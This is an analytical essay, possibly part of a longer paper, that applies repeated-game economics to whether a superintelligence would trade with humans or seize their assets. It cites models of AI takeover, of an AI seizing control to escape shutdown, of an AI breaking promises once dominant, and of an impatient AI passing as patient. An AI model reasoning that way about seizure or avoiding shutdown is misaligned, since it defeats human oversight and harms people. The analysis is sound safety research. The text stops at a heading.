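Salib and Goldstein concede that cooperation fails with an arbitrarily powerful AI, because it would lose nothing in a war and gain almost nothing from trade. They consider such an AI a remote possibility. It would need cheap weapons that killed people, left resources intact, and worked too fast for people to destroy those resources out of spite. Or it would have to face so little scarcity that it gained nothing by handing tasks to humans. They also suggest that humans could make an attack more damaging to the AI, for instance with a "dead hand" system that would cripple chip production in an emergency.

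Salib and Goldstein ask how powerful an AI must be before it has no reason at all to cooperate. The bargain can fail when an AI is much less powerful than that, because its gains from trade need only be small next to what it could take. For example, an AI that discounts the future at 2% a year will seize assets that bring it 1% a year in trade, even though it still gains from trading.

They also describe a gradual route, in which an AI could spend its trading income on weapons or on making itself more intelligent until it no longer had anything to fear from humans, and then attack. They would have the law forbid AI systems from using their wealth this way. The penalty here would also be lost trade, since the law would revoke a violator's trading rights.

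### Taxing people instead of trading with them

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Henry Thompson considers a superintelligence that humans cannot resist. It wants zinc to make paperclips, humans own the zinc, and Thompson removes the humans' means of protection one by one.

At first, a government can still punish theft. The superintelligence does best if it steals and goes unpunished, worse if it buys, and worst if it steals and is punished, so it buys if it expects punishment. It will expect punishment when a theft would do more harm than responding would cost. Its patience doesn't matter, because the punishment is immediate. Humans would let some small thefts pass because punishing them would cost more than the zinc is worth.

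Next, Thompson makes the superintelligence too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area. If the superintelligence steals all the zinc, people move part of their production to a rival's area and never move it back, which is a form of grim trigger. It can instead "skim", taking little enough that people prefer to stay.

In the third version, people can neither punish the superintelligence nor escape it. But if it takes everything, they have less reason to produce, which leaves less to steal later. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler with secure control has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' output. Such a ruler taxes them but leaves them enough to make further work worthwhile.

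The second and third versions lead to the same condition. In Thompson's symbols, S is the payoff from stealing everything once, T is the payoff per period from taxing or skimming, and s is what the superintelligence gets per period after a theft has reduced its takings. His T is therefore a tax, not the temptation payoff of the earlier tables. Taxing is at least as good as stealing when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

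This is the grim-trigger condition with temptation S, reward T and punishment s, so the threshold is (S − T)/(S − s).

The superintelligence in Thompson's model never trades, however patient it is. Thompson ranks the payoffs S > T > s > E, where E is what the superintelligence gets from trade. In every period it earns more by taxing people than by trading with them, and people do not punish it for taxing. In the version with rivals, they would lose more by moving than by letting it tax them.

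Thompson gives no numbers, but an example can illustrate the difference between taxing and trading. Suppose the first theft brings 100, and in each period taxing brings 40, trade brings 5, and stealing after the first theft brings 10. The superintelligence would keep to taxing if its discount factor were at least 60/90, or about 0.67. If it could only trade or steal, the discount factor would have to be at least 95/90, or about 1.06, which is impossible because a discount factor can't exceed 1. The superintelligence would get more by robbing people who had nearly stopped producing than by trading with people who were producing as much as they could.

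In this model, a patient superintelligence taxes people rather than taking everything they have. Thompson concludes optimistically that a superintelligence would refrain from "full predation" under surprisingly weak conditions. People would survive and keep some of what they made, but he does not claim that the superintelligence would respect their property. He suggests that it might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate, because people who trusted the rate would produce more. He also accepts that the same logic would apply to enslavement, with an owner feeding, healing and educating people as long as this increased their output.

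A tax is easier to sustain than trade because it takes more from people. In the earlier dollar example, a superintelligence that gained $6 trillion a year from trade would leave $600 trillion of human wealth alone only if its discount rate was about 1% or less. If it took a third of the world's output as a tax, it would get $40 trillion a year and would leave that wealth alone at discount rates up to about 7%.

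All this depends on s being smaller than T, so production must fall when people have nothing left to work for. A superintelligence that took over the mines and worked them with its own machines might get more zinc than the tax had brought in. If s were 50 instead of 10 in the example, the threshold for taxing would be 60/50, which is above 1, so the superintelligence would steal at any discount factor. Thompson argues that it would have better uses for its processing power, but mining machines might need very little of it.

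In his last model, a superintelligence has only one chance to take anything. People produce no more than they need to live on. If the superintelligence is patient enough, it pays them in advance to produce more. Otherwise, it ignores them.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish nor escape the superintelligence and that it is impatient. He therefore warns that training AI systems to care only about the near future, which some safety researchers propose to keep them from seeking power, might backfire. Patience has the opposite effect in Saklakov's (2026) *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, where people might shut the AI down and a more patient AI has more to gain by seizing control.

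### An AI that needs people less and less

If production after a seizure decides whether taxing is worthwhile, it matters how well a superintelligence could do without people. This is the central quantity in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026). In its model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, and the AI turns the rest into whatever it wants at a rate κ, which measures its capability. The AI is fully productive only if the human share is large enough to sustain human labour and institutions. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction θ of the full rate. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence, which ranges from 0, where it can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it does not need them.

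An AI that cooperates gets κ(1 − x). An AI that takes all the resources and does without people gets κθ. Its gain from cooperating is the difference:

κ(1 − x − θ)

The earlier calculation treated the value of human assets as a one-time gain, although land and power stations go on producing after a seizure. Mohseni's comparison fills this gap, because the AI that does without people keeps their resources permanently. Compared with that alternative, g can be negative. For example, if people get a tenth of the resources and θ is 0.95, the AI gives up 10% of what it could own for help that raises its output by only 5% of the maximum.

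For an AI that does not care about people, Mohseni proves that a division can leave both sides better off only if θ is less than 1 minus the share that people need. That share is the larger of what keeps them working and what makes them as well off as they were before AI. If AI made resources ten times as productive in human hands, a tenth of all resources would make people as well off as before. If a tenth were also enough to keep them working, exchange could keep them at that level until θ reached 0.9. The AI's capability, κ, does not affect this result because it multiplies both what the AI gets with people and what it gets without them.

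The model has no repeated rounds and no discount factor. (The paper uses the symbol δ for something else, the fraction of their former welfare that humans would lose if bargaining failed.) To find a patience threshold, suppose that the AI can seize everything in a period when people have already done their work, so that it gets the full κ once and κθ in every later period. The temptation is κ, the reward is κ(1 − x) and the punishment is κθ, so the threshold is

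δ* = x/(1 − θ)

If people get a tenth of the resources, the threshold is 0.2 at θ = 0.5, 0.5 at θ = 0.8, and 1 at θ = 0.9. At θ = 0.9, people still account for a tenth of what the AI can produce, but the bargain is impossible at every level of patience. When we treated the assets as a one-time gain, by contrast, any positive value of trade was enough for a sufficiently patient superintelligence.

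Humans might also be able to damage the AI. Mohseni writes γ for the output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its maximum output. If that loss recurred in every period after a seizure, the threshold for the discount factor would become x/(1 − θ + γ). Even a completely independent AI would then leave people a tenth of the resources if γ were 0.2 and its discount factor were at least 0.5. But if humans can do only a fixed amount of damage while the AI's output keeps growing, γ shrinks towards zero. An AI deterred only by this threat would be better off if people did not exist, so Mohseni does not count such a peace as mutualism.

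A lasting bargain can still be bad for humans, as it was under Thompson's tax. An AI with almost all the bargaining power only has to offer people what they would have if talks failed, or enough to keep them working if that is more. If people would lose 60% of their pre-AI welfare in a breakdown, the AI could offer them as little as 40% of it. Mohseni counts patience among the sources of bargaining power, so a more patient AI might keep its bargains longer but also demand better terms for itself.

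Competition does not solve this problem. If several AIs competed for human partners, they would bid the human share up to 1 − θ, where the winner gains nothing from the partnership. Putting x = 1 − θ into the formula gives a threshold of 1, so the AI has the least reason to honour the terms that are best for humans. If instead several groups of people can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have with no deal. The AI then has a stronger reason to keep buying, but the sellers barely benefit.

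Mohseni applies the result to the proposal for AI rights. Contracts and property support repeated trade only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules, and the gains from trade disappear as the AI becomes more independent. After that, only another AI with its own reason to care about people, or a constraint built into the first AI, could enforce laws that protect them.

The argument assumes that as an AI becomes more capable, its independence rises and the penalty humans can impose on it falls. Mohseni defends these assumptions but does not derive them. If only people could do some essential work, θ would stay below 1, which could preserve the bargain. Mohseni also accepts that people would lose nothing if an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they own, but thinks this unlikely for an AI with open-ended goals, because it could always use more resources.

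### A promise with no penalty

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider a different kind of deal in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A young AI is indifferent to people but still weak enough for them to shut down. They let it grow into a superintelligence in return for its promise to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future that people would find wonderful.

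Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break this promise. People sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them because evolution gave them a general dislike of cheating, and Yudkowsky and Soares see little chance that training would give an AI the same instinct. Without it, the AI would need a practical reason to keep its word, but people would have no way to punish it once it was a superintelligence.

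In this deal, people deliver once, at the start, and the AI delivers its side later. The AI gives up resources in every period that it keeps the promise, and would lose nothing afterwards by breaking it. The reward is therefore lower than the punishment and the threshold is above 1, so even an AI that valued the distant future as much as the present would break the promise. This conclusion depends entirely on the premise that people would have nothing left to withhold. Salib and Goldstein would answer that people could withhold their future work, so the dispute is about whether that work would still be worth anything to a superintelligence.

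In models of repeated play, game theorists usually avoid the problem of a known last round by making the number of rounds uncertain, on the grounds that people in real life never know when they will meet again. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in a footnote in the supplement that it is sometimes obvious that the game is over, as when one party becomes so dominant that it need not fear retaliation. Their example is the European powers that drove Native Americans off land promised to them by treaty.

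A dominant party faces no threat of force, but it can still lose by ending trade. If it gains enough from trade and values the future enough, it will keep its word to people who could never fight back. The Europeans were effectively in the last round because the land was worth more to them than anything they expected to gain by honouring the treaties. A superintelligence would be in the same position if g were small enough compared with A, even if it was not certain that the game was over.

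### Patience that people cannot observe

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if a superintelligence had enough reason to keep a bargain, people could not tell it apart from one that did not. They compare the problem to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000, so the buyer should be at least 80% sure that the car works. But if the dealers can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars, they will bring out the broken ones.

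Agents can cooperate more easily if they can inspect each other. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, designed FairBot, a program that reads another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate even in a single round. Yudkowsky and Soares think that two superintelligences could make deals this way. They think humans could not take part, because people cannot read an AI's mind well enough and would have to predict the decisions of the system it will become.

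The difficulty also applies to the patience condition. People could roughly estimate g and A from what an AI buys and what it could take, but they have no comparable way to measure δ. Asking the AI would not help, because an impatient AI would benefit from being thought patient.

Good behaviour would not reveal how patient a superintelligence is. While g/A is 1/10, the threshold is 0.9, so a superintelligence with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 and one with 0.999 would both keep the bargain, perhaps for decades. If g/A then fell to 1/100, the threshold would rise to 0.99 and the less patient one would seize everything. Years of good behaviour show only that an AI was patient enough for the temptations it had already faced, and the temptation is greatest once it can take everything while losing little.

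Maor and Solan (2014), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, study grim trigger between players who cannot observe each other's patience. With their payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it would be enough for both discount factors to be above 1/3 if the players knew each other's. If they do not, each must also think the other is likely enough to cooperate. That depends on whether the other is just as confident about them, so each must also have beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on without end.

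A more patient player needs less confidence that the other will cooperate. With these payoffs, a player with a δ of 0.5 has to be at least 50% sure, while a player with a δ of 0.9 needs to be only about 6% sure. A patient player can take a chance on a stranger because, if cheated, it loses 1 in the first round and can protect itself after that.

Humans could not test a superintelligence with so little at stake, because a betrayal would take everything they own and perhaps their lives. If they stood to lose nine times as much from a betrayal as they would gain from a lasting bargain, they would have to be 90% sure the superintelligence would keep the bargain before choosing to depend on it.

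Their doubts would also change the superintelligence's best strategy. A risk of shutdown has the same effect as impatience, so a superintelligence that would keep a bargain with people who trusted it might do better to seize people's assets first if it expected them to try to shut it down out of fear.

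## When greater patience favours seizure

A more patient superintelligence gives more weight to the trade it would lose by cheating, but also to the future income from whatever it seizes. The grim-trigger formula includes only the first effect, because it assumes that cheating brings a one-time gain. Seized land and power stations go on producing, as in Mohseni's model, so a very patient superintelligence is not necessarily a safe one.

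### Spoils that keep paying

Suppose that seizure brings a one-time gain c, such as stockpiles of metal and fuel, and also an income f in every period, including the first, from assets that keep producing. Trade still brings g in every period. Keeping the bargain is worth g/(1 − δ), and seizure is worth c + f/(1 − δ). The bargain holds when g − f ≥ (1 − δ)c, so if c is positive the patience threshold is

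δ* = 1 − (g − f)/c

This is the grim-trigger formula with a temptation of c + f, a reward of g and a punishment of f. When f is zero, it reduces to the earlier 1 − g/A. With a one-time gain of 100 and a trade value of 1, the threshold depends on f as follows:

| Lasting income from seizure (f) | Patience threshold δ* | Highest yearly discount rate ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.50% |
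| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Once the spoils yield as much each year as trade does, no amount of patience can sustain the bargain. Patience raises the value of trade and of the spoils in the same proportion, so only the amount by which trade exceeds the spoils works in people's favour. For example, raising δ from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the value of a stream of 1 a year from 100 to 1,000, and that of a stream of 0.5 from 50 to 500. If seizure brings nothing but income, so that c is zero, the superintelligence compares g with f and patience makes no difference.

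In the earlier dollar example, trade was worth $6 trillion a year and human wealth was $600 trillion. Suppose a fifth of that wealth consisted of land, mines and power plants that would yield the superintelligence 5% a year. Seizing them would bring in $6 trillion a year, as much as trade. The bargain would then fail at every level of patience, even if the other four fifths were worth very little to the superintelligence.

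If the assets needed people to run them, the income f would be small. This is why Henry Thompson's patient superintelligence prefers taxing people to seizing their assets.

### Investing the proceeds

A superintelligence can turn a one-time gain into a lasting one by investing it. In the first row of the table, c is 100, g is 1 and f is 0. Suppose the superintelligence can earn 2% a year by building machines. It seizes the 100, uses 1 in the first year, the same amount it would have gained from trade, and invests the other 99, which bring in 1.98 a year from then on. It is no worse off in the first year and almost twice as well off in every later one, so it should seize the assets whatever its discount rate. Under the formula, a superintelligence with a δ of 0.9999 would have counted as safe.

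The return on investment has replaced the discount rate. Seizure is the better choice for the AI at any level of patience if the return is above 1/99 (about 1.01%, the ρ* in the table's first row). A fast-growing AI economy would probably offer much more than that, so patience could protect people only if the value of trading with them grew at a similar pace.

### Why governments repay foreign loans

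Economists have argued over this problem in the case of sovereign debt, the money governments owe. A lender can rarely collect from a foreign government through the courts. Much like a person trading with a superintelligence, it can do little more than stop dealing with the borrower.

Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) argued in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* that the threat to stop lending can be enough to make a country repay. A country borrows after a crop failure and repays after a good harvest because it knows another failure will come and wants to be able to borrow again. If it refuses to repay, lenders may cut it off for good, and its people will have to consume less in every bad year. The benefit of default grows with the size of the debt, so lenders can set a debt ceiling at which that benefit equals the value of future credit. The more a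 country's income varies, the higher the ceiling can be.

This is grim trigger with future credit in the role of g, and it has the same problem in last rounds. Eaton and Gersovitz point out that a fast-growing country may have less reason to repay because it does not expect to need another loan.

Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, proved that the threat fails if the country can save abroad. For example, a country might owe 100, the most its lenders allow, at 5% interest. After a good harvest it is due to pay 15, including 5 in interest, which would cut its debt to 90. If the next harvest failed, the country would owe 4.5 in interest and borrow 10, so it would receive a net 5.5 and again owe 100.

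If the country instead defaults in the good year, it can put 10 of the 15 into a foreign bank account and keep the other 5. By the bad year the account holds 10.5, which the country withdraws. It is 5 better off in each year than if it had honoured the loan, and it has the same protection against the bad harvest.

The country can continue like this indefinitely. Its account balance always equals the gap between the ceiling and what it would have owed. The debt could never have exceeded the ceiling, so the account never falls below zero and the bank never has to trust the country. Every year the country saves the interest on 100. It will therefore default once its debt reaches the ceiling, and lenders who foresee this will not lend that much. The same argument applies to any lower ceiling, so they lend nothing.

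Bulow and Rogoff prove the general case, in which harvests are uncertain, by replacing the bank account with insurance contracts that the country pays for in advance. They assume that lenders compete and that the country is too small to affect the world interest rate. Their only assumption about the country's preferences is that it would rather have more than less, so no degree of patience would make it repay. If lenders can impose direct penalties, such as seizing the country's assets abroad, they can lend up to the expected value of those penalties, but a good repayment record does not let the country borrow more than that.

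The country can default and still get the service its old lenders provided, because other institutions sell it. Bulow and Rogoff note that if switching to new institutions is costly, the country can borrow up to the cost of switching. For a superintelligence, the equivalent is the cost of replacing the work people did for it. If AI workers running on the chips it had seized could do the same jobs, the seizure would cover that cost. If some human work had no substitute at any price, the argument would fail and patience would matter again.

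### Replies to Bulow and Rogoff

The replies mostly dispute that a defaulter can save so easily. In their review *Sovereign Debt*, Aguiar and Amador (2013) first point out that creditors can sue to take a defaulter's overseas assets. Eaton and Gersovitz had already remarked that this might leave the defaulter with no safer way to save than gold. Bulow and Rogoff agree that this is why countries do not simply default and start saving, but they count it as a legal penalty. No court could recover assets from a superintelligence that had just taken them by force.

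Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, object that Bulow and Rogoff let the new bank make a binding promise to pay the country later. In Kletzer and Wright's model nobody can make binding promises, so every payment is voluntary. A borrower that defaults gets no more credit until it pays enough to give the lender it cheated the gains from their relationship. If another lender deals with the borrower in the meantime, the existing lenders make it worthwhile for the borrower to cheat the newcomer, which discourages anyone from stepping in. The two sides also have no reason to agree to call off the punishment, since it does not waste their future gains. This makes lending possible without courts, but only because a defaulter needs someone else to hold its savings, whereas a superintelligence that turned seized metal into its own machines would not.

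Aguiar and Amador also describe work by Cole and Kehoe, in which a government that loses its reputation with lenders loses it in other dealings too. Bulow and Rogoff allow for this, but the losses elsewhere then set the limit on borrowing. A superintelligence that robbed people might similarly lose the trust of other AI systems. If it depended on them, that loss could deter it even when the loss of human trade did not. Amador has argued that a government made up of rival groups cannot keep up a savings plan, because each group wants to spend the fund. A superintelligence with one stable set of goals would not face this obstacle.

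*Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt* (Hellwig and Lorenzoni, 2009) gives the reply that applies most directly to a superintelligence. It shows that countries can sustain debt when the interest rate is low enough. In the example above, the country's yearly gain from default was the interest on 100, which is zero when the interest rate is zero. Likewise, whether the loss of trade deters a superintelligence depends on how much it could earn on what it seized.

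### Fighting now to be stronger later

Patience makes no difference in the debt argument, but it does harm in some models of conflict. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, study rivals for whom winning now brings strength later. The more the rivals value the future, the more they waste on the struggle. They also waste more when initial resources are larger, when resources can grow faster, and when conflict is more effective.

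Their model does not let the two sides settle. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) adds that option. Two sides compete in every period for a prize, and each must pay for arms to keep its position, because neither can make a binding promise to disarm. They can divide the prize and go on paying for arms, or they can fight. A fight destroys part of that period's prize, but the winner then holds the whole prize forever and needs no more arms.

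Let D be the damage from a fight and E the total that the two sides spend on arms in each period. Fighting costs them D once and saves them E in every later period, which is worth Eδ/(1 − δ) today. They fight if the saving is larger than the damage, that is, if

δ > D/(D + E)

The condition does not depend on the odds of winning, because the stronger side already gets a larger share in a settlement. If the sides are patient, a small cost of keeping the peace is enough to start a war. If war would cause damage of 30 and peace requires yearly spending of only 1, they fight when δ is above 30/31, or about 0.97. For a superintelligence, that spending could include the cost of guarding its machines against sabotage. If the sides can choose how much to spend, patience makes the problem worse by raising their spending. When a fight would destroy half of the prize, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more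 than doubles what each side spends.

McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, a pair competed for 100 points a round. If both chose "split", each got 50 points and paid a fee of 30, leaving 20 in every round. If either chose "flip", the computer tossed a fair coin. The winner got 40 in the first round and 100 in each later one, while the loser lost 30 in the first round and got nothing after that. Each pair chose once for the whole match, and students met a new partner in each match.

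The experimenters varied the chance that a match would continue to another round, which serves as δ. The formula predicts flipping when δ is above 30/(30 + 60), or one third. Substituting one player's average payoffs into δ* = 1 − (g − f)/c gives the same threshold. Splitting brings 20 a round, while flipping brings an average of 5 in the first round and 50 in each later one, so g is 20, f is 50 and c is −45. Because c is negative here, the inequality reverses, and patience above the threshold leads to a fight.

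| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from flipping | Students who chose to flip | Pairs that both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The students flipped far more often when the match could continue. They flipped at similar rates at continuation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75, which fits the theory, since both are above one third. Individuals varied a good deal. Of the 72 students, 39 flipped more often at both higher probabilities than at zero, 5 never flipped and 3 always did.

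The experiment shows that many people will pay for a decisive win when they have long enough to benefit from it. It could not show whether the threat of later retaliation would have restrained them, because nobody had a second move. McBride and Skaperdas accept that such threats might keep the peace in some settings, but a rival who can never challenge the winner again cannot retaliate. Humans who lost to a superintelligence would be in that position, except that they could refuse to work.

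### An AI that people might shut down

Saklakov's model adds a different reason for a patient AI to attack. The AI earns a fixed reward r in every step while it is running, and people shut it down with probability p in each step if it leaves them in control. It can instead seize control. This always succeeds, but the AI gets no reward in that step and pays a cost C. Afterwards it earns r in every step with no risk of shutdown. With δ as its discount factor, the two choices are worth:

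Leaving people in control: r/(1 − δ(1 − p))

Seizing control: δr/(1 − δ) − C

If the only cost of seizing control is the lost reward, the AI gains by doing so when δ is above (1 − √p)/(1 − p), where p is the risk of shutdown per step. For a 1% risk, that is about 0.91. Saklakov proves that the gain from seizing control always rises with δ, so a patient enough AI will act despite any finite further cost. At δ = 0.99 and a 1% risk, staying under human control is worth about 50 steps of reward and seizing control is worth 99, so the AI would accept a further cost of up to 48.75 steps. At δ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would accept only about 3.7. An AI with a δ of 0.5 would not act even if the risk were 50% and there were no further cost.

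A risk of shutdown weakens the bargain in the same way as impatience. In Saklakov's model, seizure also removes that risk, which protects all of the AI's future income, not just what it earns from trade with people. That income could be far larger than anything humans own.

People contribute nothing to the AI's reward in this model, but trade is easy to add. If trading with people doubled the AI's income until it seized control, the threshold at a 1% risk and no cost would rise from 0.91 to 0.99. If trade added only 1%, the threshold would barely move. Neither amount of trade deters the most patient AI, because peace lasts 100 steps on average and control lasts forever. Without trade, lowering the chance of shutdown to 0.01% per step also raises the threshold to 0.99.

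People might not be willing to lower the risk of shutdown. Saklakov argues that if they know the AI would lose nothing by seizing control, they will try to shut it down first. The model exaggerates the danger because every takeover in it succeeds. A failed attempt might lead to certain shutdown, which would make a patient AI more cautious.

### When patience protects people

As δ approaches 1, one-time gains and losses matter less compared with what the superintelligence can expect in every later period, so patience pushes it towards whichever choice gives it more in the long run. Both g and f should include everything that recurs, such as the resources it spends guarding against people or the income it would lose to a shutdown. The effect of patience then depends on whether g or f is larger and on whether seizure brings an initial gain or loss.

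| | Seizure brings a one-time gain | Seizure has a one-time cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade pays more than the spoils (g > f)** | Keeps the bargain only if patient enough | Keeps the bargain at any patience |
| **The spoils pay more than trade (f > g)** | Seizes at any patience | Seizes only if patient enough |

Patience protects people only when seizure brings a one-time gain and trade is worth more in the long run. If a superintelligence would lose a lot in a war but then gain more from the spoils than it would from trade, an impatient one would be safer than a patient one.

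A superintelligence could also move from the top row to the bottom one as it learned to do without people. Suppose that seizure would bring c = 100 at once plus f = 1 a year, starting in the first year, and that trade is worth 3 a year but falls by 10% every year. The superintelligence does best to wait until a year's trade is worth less than f + (1 − δ)c. With a δ of 0.99, it seizes the assets after four years. With a δ of 0.999, it waits ten. Even a superintelligence that hardly discounted the future would wait only eleven, because by then a year's trade would be worth less than the yearly income from seizure.

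## Whether humans would carry out the threat, and what would lower the threshold

Every threshold so far assumes that people stop trading with a superintelligence once it breaks a bargain. Whether they would depends on how much it has taken.

After a total seizure, trade ends without anyone deciding to end it, because people who have lost their land, machines and power supply, or their lives, have almost nothing left to sell. Survivors who could still work are a partial exception. They would be hungry and would probably sell their labour for food on almost any terms, so the superintelligence would keep some of the benefits of trade. That raises the punishment payoff P and therefore the threshold.

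After a small theft, both sides would still gain from trading. Suppose that trade brings people 50 a year, mostly in medicines and energy, and brings the superintelligence 1 a year, as ordinary trade with a vastly larger partner can. The superintelligence then takes a power station worth 5 that it had promised to leave alone. Under grim trigger, people would stop trading forever, giving up 50 a year to deprive it of 1. People in experiments do sometimes pay to punish a cheat, but a government that would lose a cancer treatment by punishing the theft would have strong reasons to let it go. A superintelligence that expected this would take the power station, and perhaps another one the year after. If it hid the theft for a decade, people would be even more likely to forgive it, because they would be weighing an old loss against all their future trade.

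So the better the terms of trade are for humans, the harder it is to believe that they would walk away.

### Punishments that the victim wants to carry out

Farrell and Maskin doubted that players would carry out punishments that hurt both of them. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation in which both players would do better by switching to what it prescribes in another situation. Grim trigger fails this test in the prisoner's dilemma because, once the punishment starts, both players would rather go back to cooperating. Farrell and Maskin also described punishments that pass the test.

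A threat can be plausible if only the cheater suffers from the punishment. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat, while a lone cheater gets 3 and the victim gets −1. After a breach, the cheater must cooperate for one round while the victim cheats, and then both return to cooperating. The victim earns 3 in that round instead of 2, so they have no reason to call off the punishment. The original cheater gains 1 by cheating and loses 3 a round later, so cheating does not pay if δ is at least 1/3. At that level of patience, the cheater also does at least as well by accepting the punishment, because refusing means facing the same demand in the next round. Grim trigger has the same threshold, (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3, so in this game the players can replace its implausible threat with a plausible one without needing more patience.

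The equivalent for a superintelligence is compensation. Suppose again that it takes a power station worth 5, gains 1 a year from trade, and has a δ of 0.9. People refuse to trade until it hands over goods that cost it 6. Paying a year later costs it 5.4 in today's terms, which is more than the station is worth, but it will pay because the trade that follows is worth 10 to it. In general, compensation can deter a theft of value a, committed while trade goes on, if δ is at least a/(a + g). Here that threshold is 0.83, the same as for a permanent boycott. Compensation is no better than a boycott at deterring the seizure of everything, because the superintelligence would never pay more than its future trade is worth.

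Compensation also requires people to hold out until the superintelligence pays, and for each year of waiting they lose 50 and it loses 1. Farrell and Maskin find a related problem among firms that share a market. If two firms collude on prices and split the largest possible profit, no renegotiation-proof agreement can give either firm less than about 32% of it. Below that share, no punishment could hold the smaller firm to so little while leaving the larger firm with as much as it had before. For firms that choose quantities instead of prices, the minimum share is a ninth. A superintelligence that received 1 out of every 51 units of gain would be like a firm whose share is too small.

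In *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Evans and Maskin (1989) proved that almost every two-player game has at least one efficient equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof if the players are patient enough. This result may not apply to bargains between humanity and a superintelligence, because humanity is not a single player.

### One victim or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people each own assets worth 1,000 to the superintelligence, and it gains 1 per period from trading with each of them. If it robs one person and only that person stops trading, it gains 1,000 once and loses 1 per period, so robbery is worthwhile unless δ is at least 0.999.

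If everyone stops trading with the superintelligence after a robbery, it gets 1,999 in the period of the robbery (the 1,000 it steals plus 999 from trade with the other people) and nothing afterward. By behaving honestly, it would get 1,000 in every period. The threshold is therefore (1,999 − 1,000)/1,999, or about 0.50.

It could also rob many people at once:

| People robbed at once | Threshold if only the victims stop trading | Threshold if everyone stops trading |
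|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

A universal boycott makes it foolish for a moderately patient superintelligence to rob people one at a time, but it would still do better by robbing everyone at once than by keeping its bargains. The boycott therefore protects people only if something else, such as the losses the superintelligence would suffer in a war, rules out a total seizure.

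Solidarity helps protect people whose property is unusually tempting. If half of the 1,000 people owned 1,900 each and the other half owned 100 each, a rich person boycotting alone would be safe only at a δ of about 0.9995 or higher. If everyone were ready to boycott, a δ of 0.999 would be enough to protect them all.

Each person who was not robbed gains by continuing to trade while the others boycott, but a boycott can lower the threshold without everyone taking part. If n people join the victim, the threshold for robbing one person is 999/(1,000 + n), which is 0.91 with 100 supporters and 0.67 with 500. This assumes that the superintelligence loses a full unit for every person who stops trading. If people can replace one another, it loses much less. For example, if 1,000 people bring it 1,000 units per period but 900 would still bring it 990, a boycott by 100 people would lower the threshold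 only to about 0.99.

### How merchant guilds held an embargo together

Medieval rulers could rob foreign merchants much as a superintelligence could rob people. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in 1994 that merchant guilds existed largely to solve this problem. Greif's chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* sets out the model and the history behind it.

In the model, a city taxes foreign trade and can save money by not protecting whichever merchants it chooses. At the most profitable volume of trade, one more merchant would add nothing to total profit. The city therefore loses almost nothing if a few merchants it cheats never return, and no amount of patience will keep it honest. The same is true if the victims' friends also stay away, as long as the number who do is at most some fixed multiple of the number of victims.

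A guild changes this if it can call an embargo that every merchant observes. The city then risks all its future tax revenue if it cheats anyone. If the city taxes each unit of trade at τ and spends c per unit on protection, it stays honest when its discount factor δ is at least c/τ. For example, a city that spends half its tax revenue on protection needs a δ of at least 0.5 to stay honest.

Embargoes are hard to sustain because each merchant who keeps trading becomes more valuable to the city. The city can therefore offer generous terms to anyone who breaks the embargo, and it has good reason to honour them. So guilds needed a way to discipline their own members. Many had exclusive trading rights in their home towns and could expel a member who broke an embargo.

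The history of Bruges shows how much merchants' ability to enforce an embargo mattered. In 1280 almost all the foreign merchants there, including the Germans, moved their business to Aardenburg, and after two years Bruges agreed to better terms. It then kept its word to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans, whose local office could not punish merchants back in their home towns. During an embargo on Norway in 1284, the German towns shut the merchants of Bremen out of all their foreign offices for refusing to take part. By 1307 the Germans could enforce an embargo on Bruges without other foreign merchants, and the city gave way. When they imposed another in 1358, Bruges offered trading privileges to Cologne, which refused them, and Bruges came to terms with the Germans in 1360.

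Economists dispute what made the embargoes work. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2012), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that guilds did not need to punish their own members, only to restrict membership. Other scholars think guilds mainly helped merchants and rulers share monopoly profits at everyone else's expense.

A human embargo of a superintelligence would need nearly every government to forbid its citizens to trade, and to keep forbidding it while the superintelligence offered cures and cheap energy to whichever country gave in. The German towns sustained their embargo, but against a city that could not send an army after them. An embargo also could not raise the threshold's denominator if the superintelligence robbed everyone at once, because no untouched trading partners would be left to withdraw. To make a total seizure less attractive, people would have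 to reduce what it brings in or increase what the superintelligence has to lose.

### Making seizure cost more

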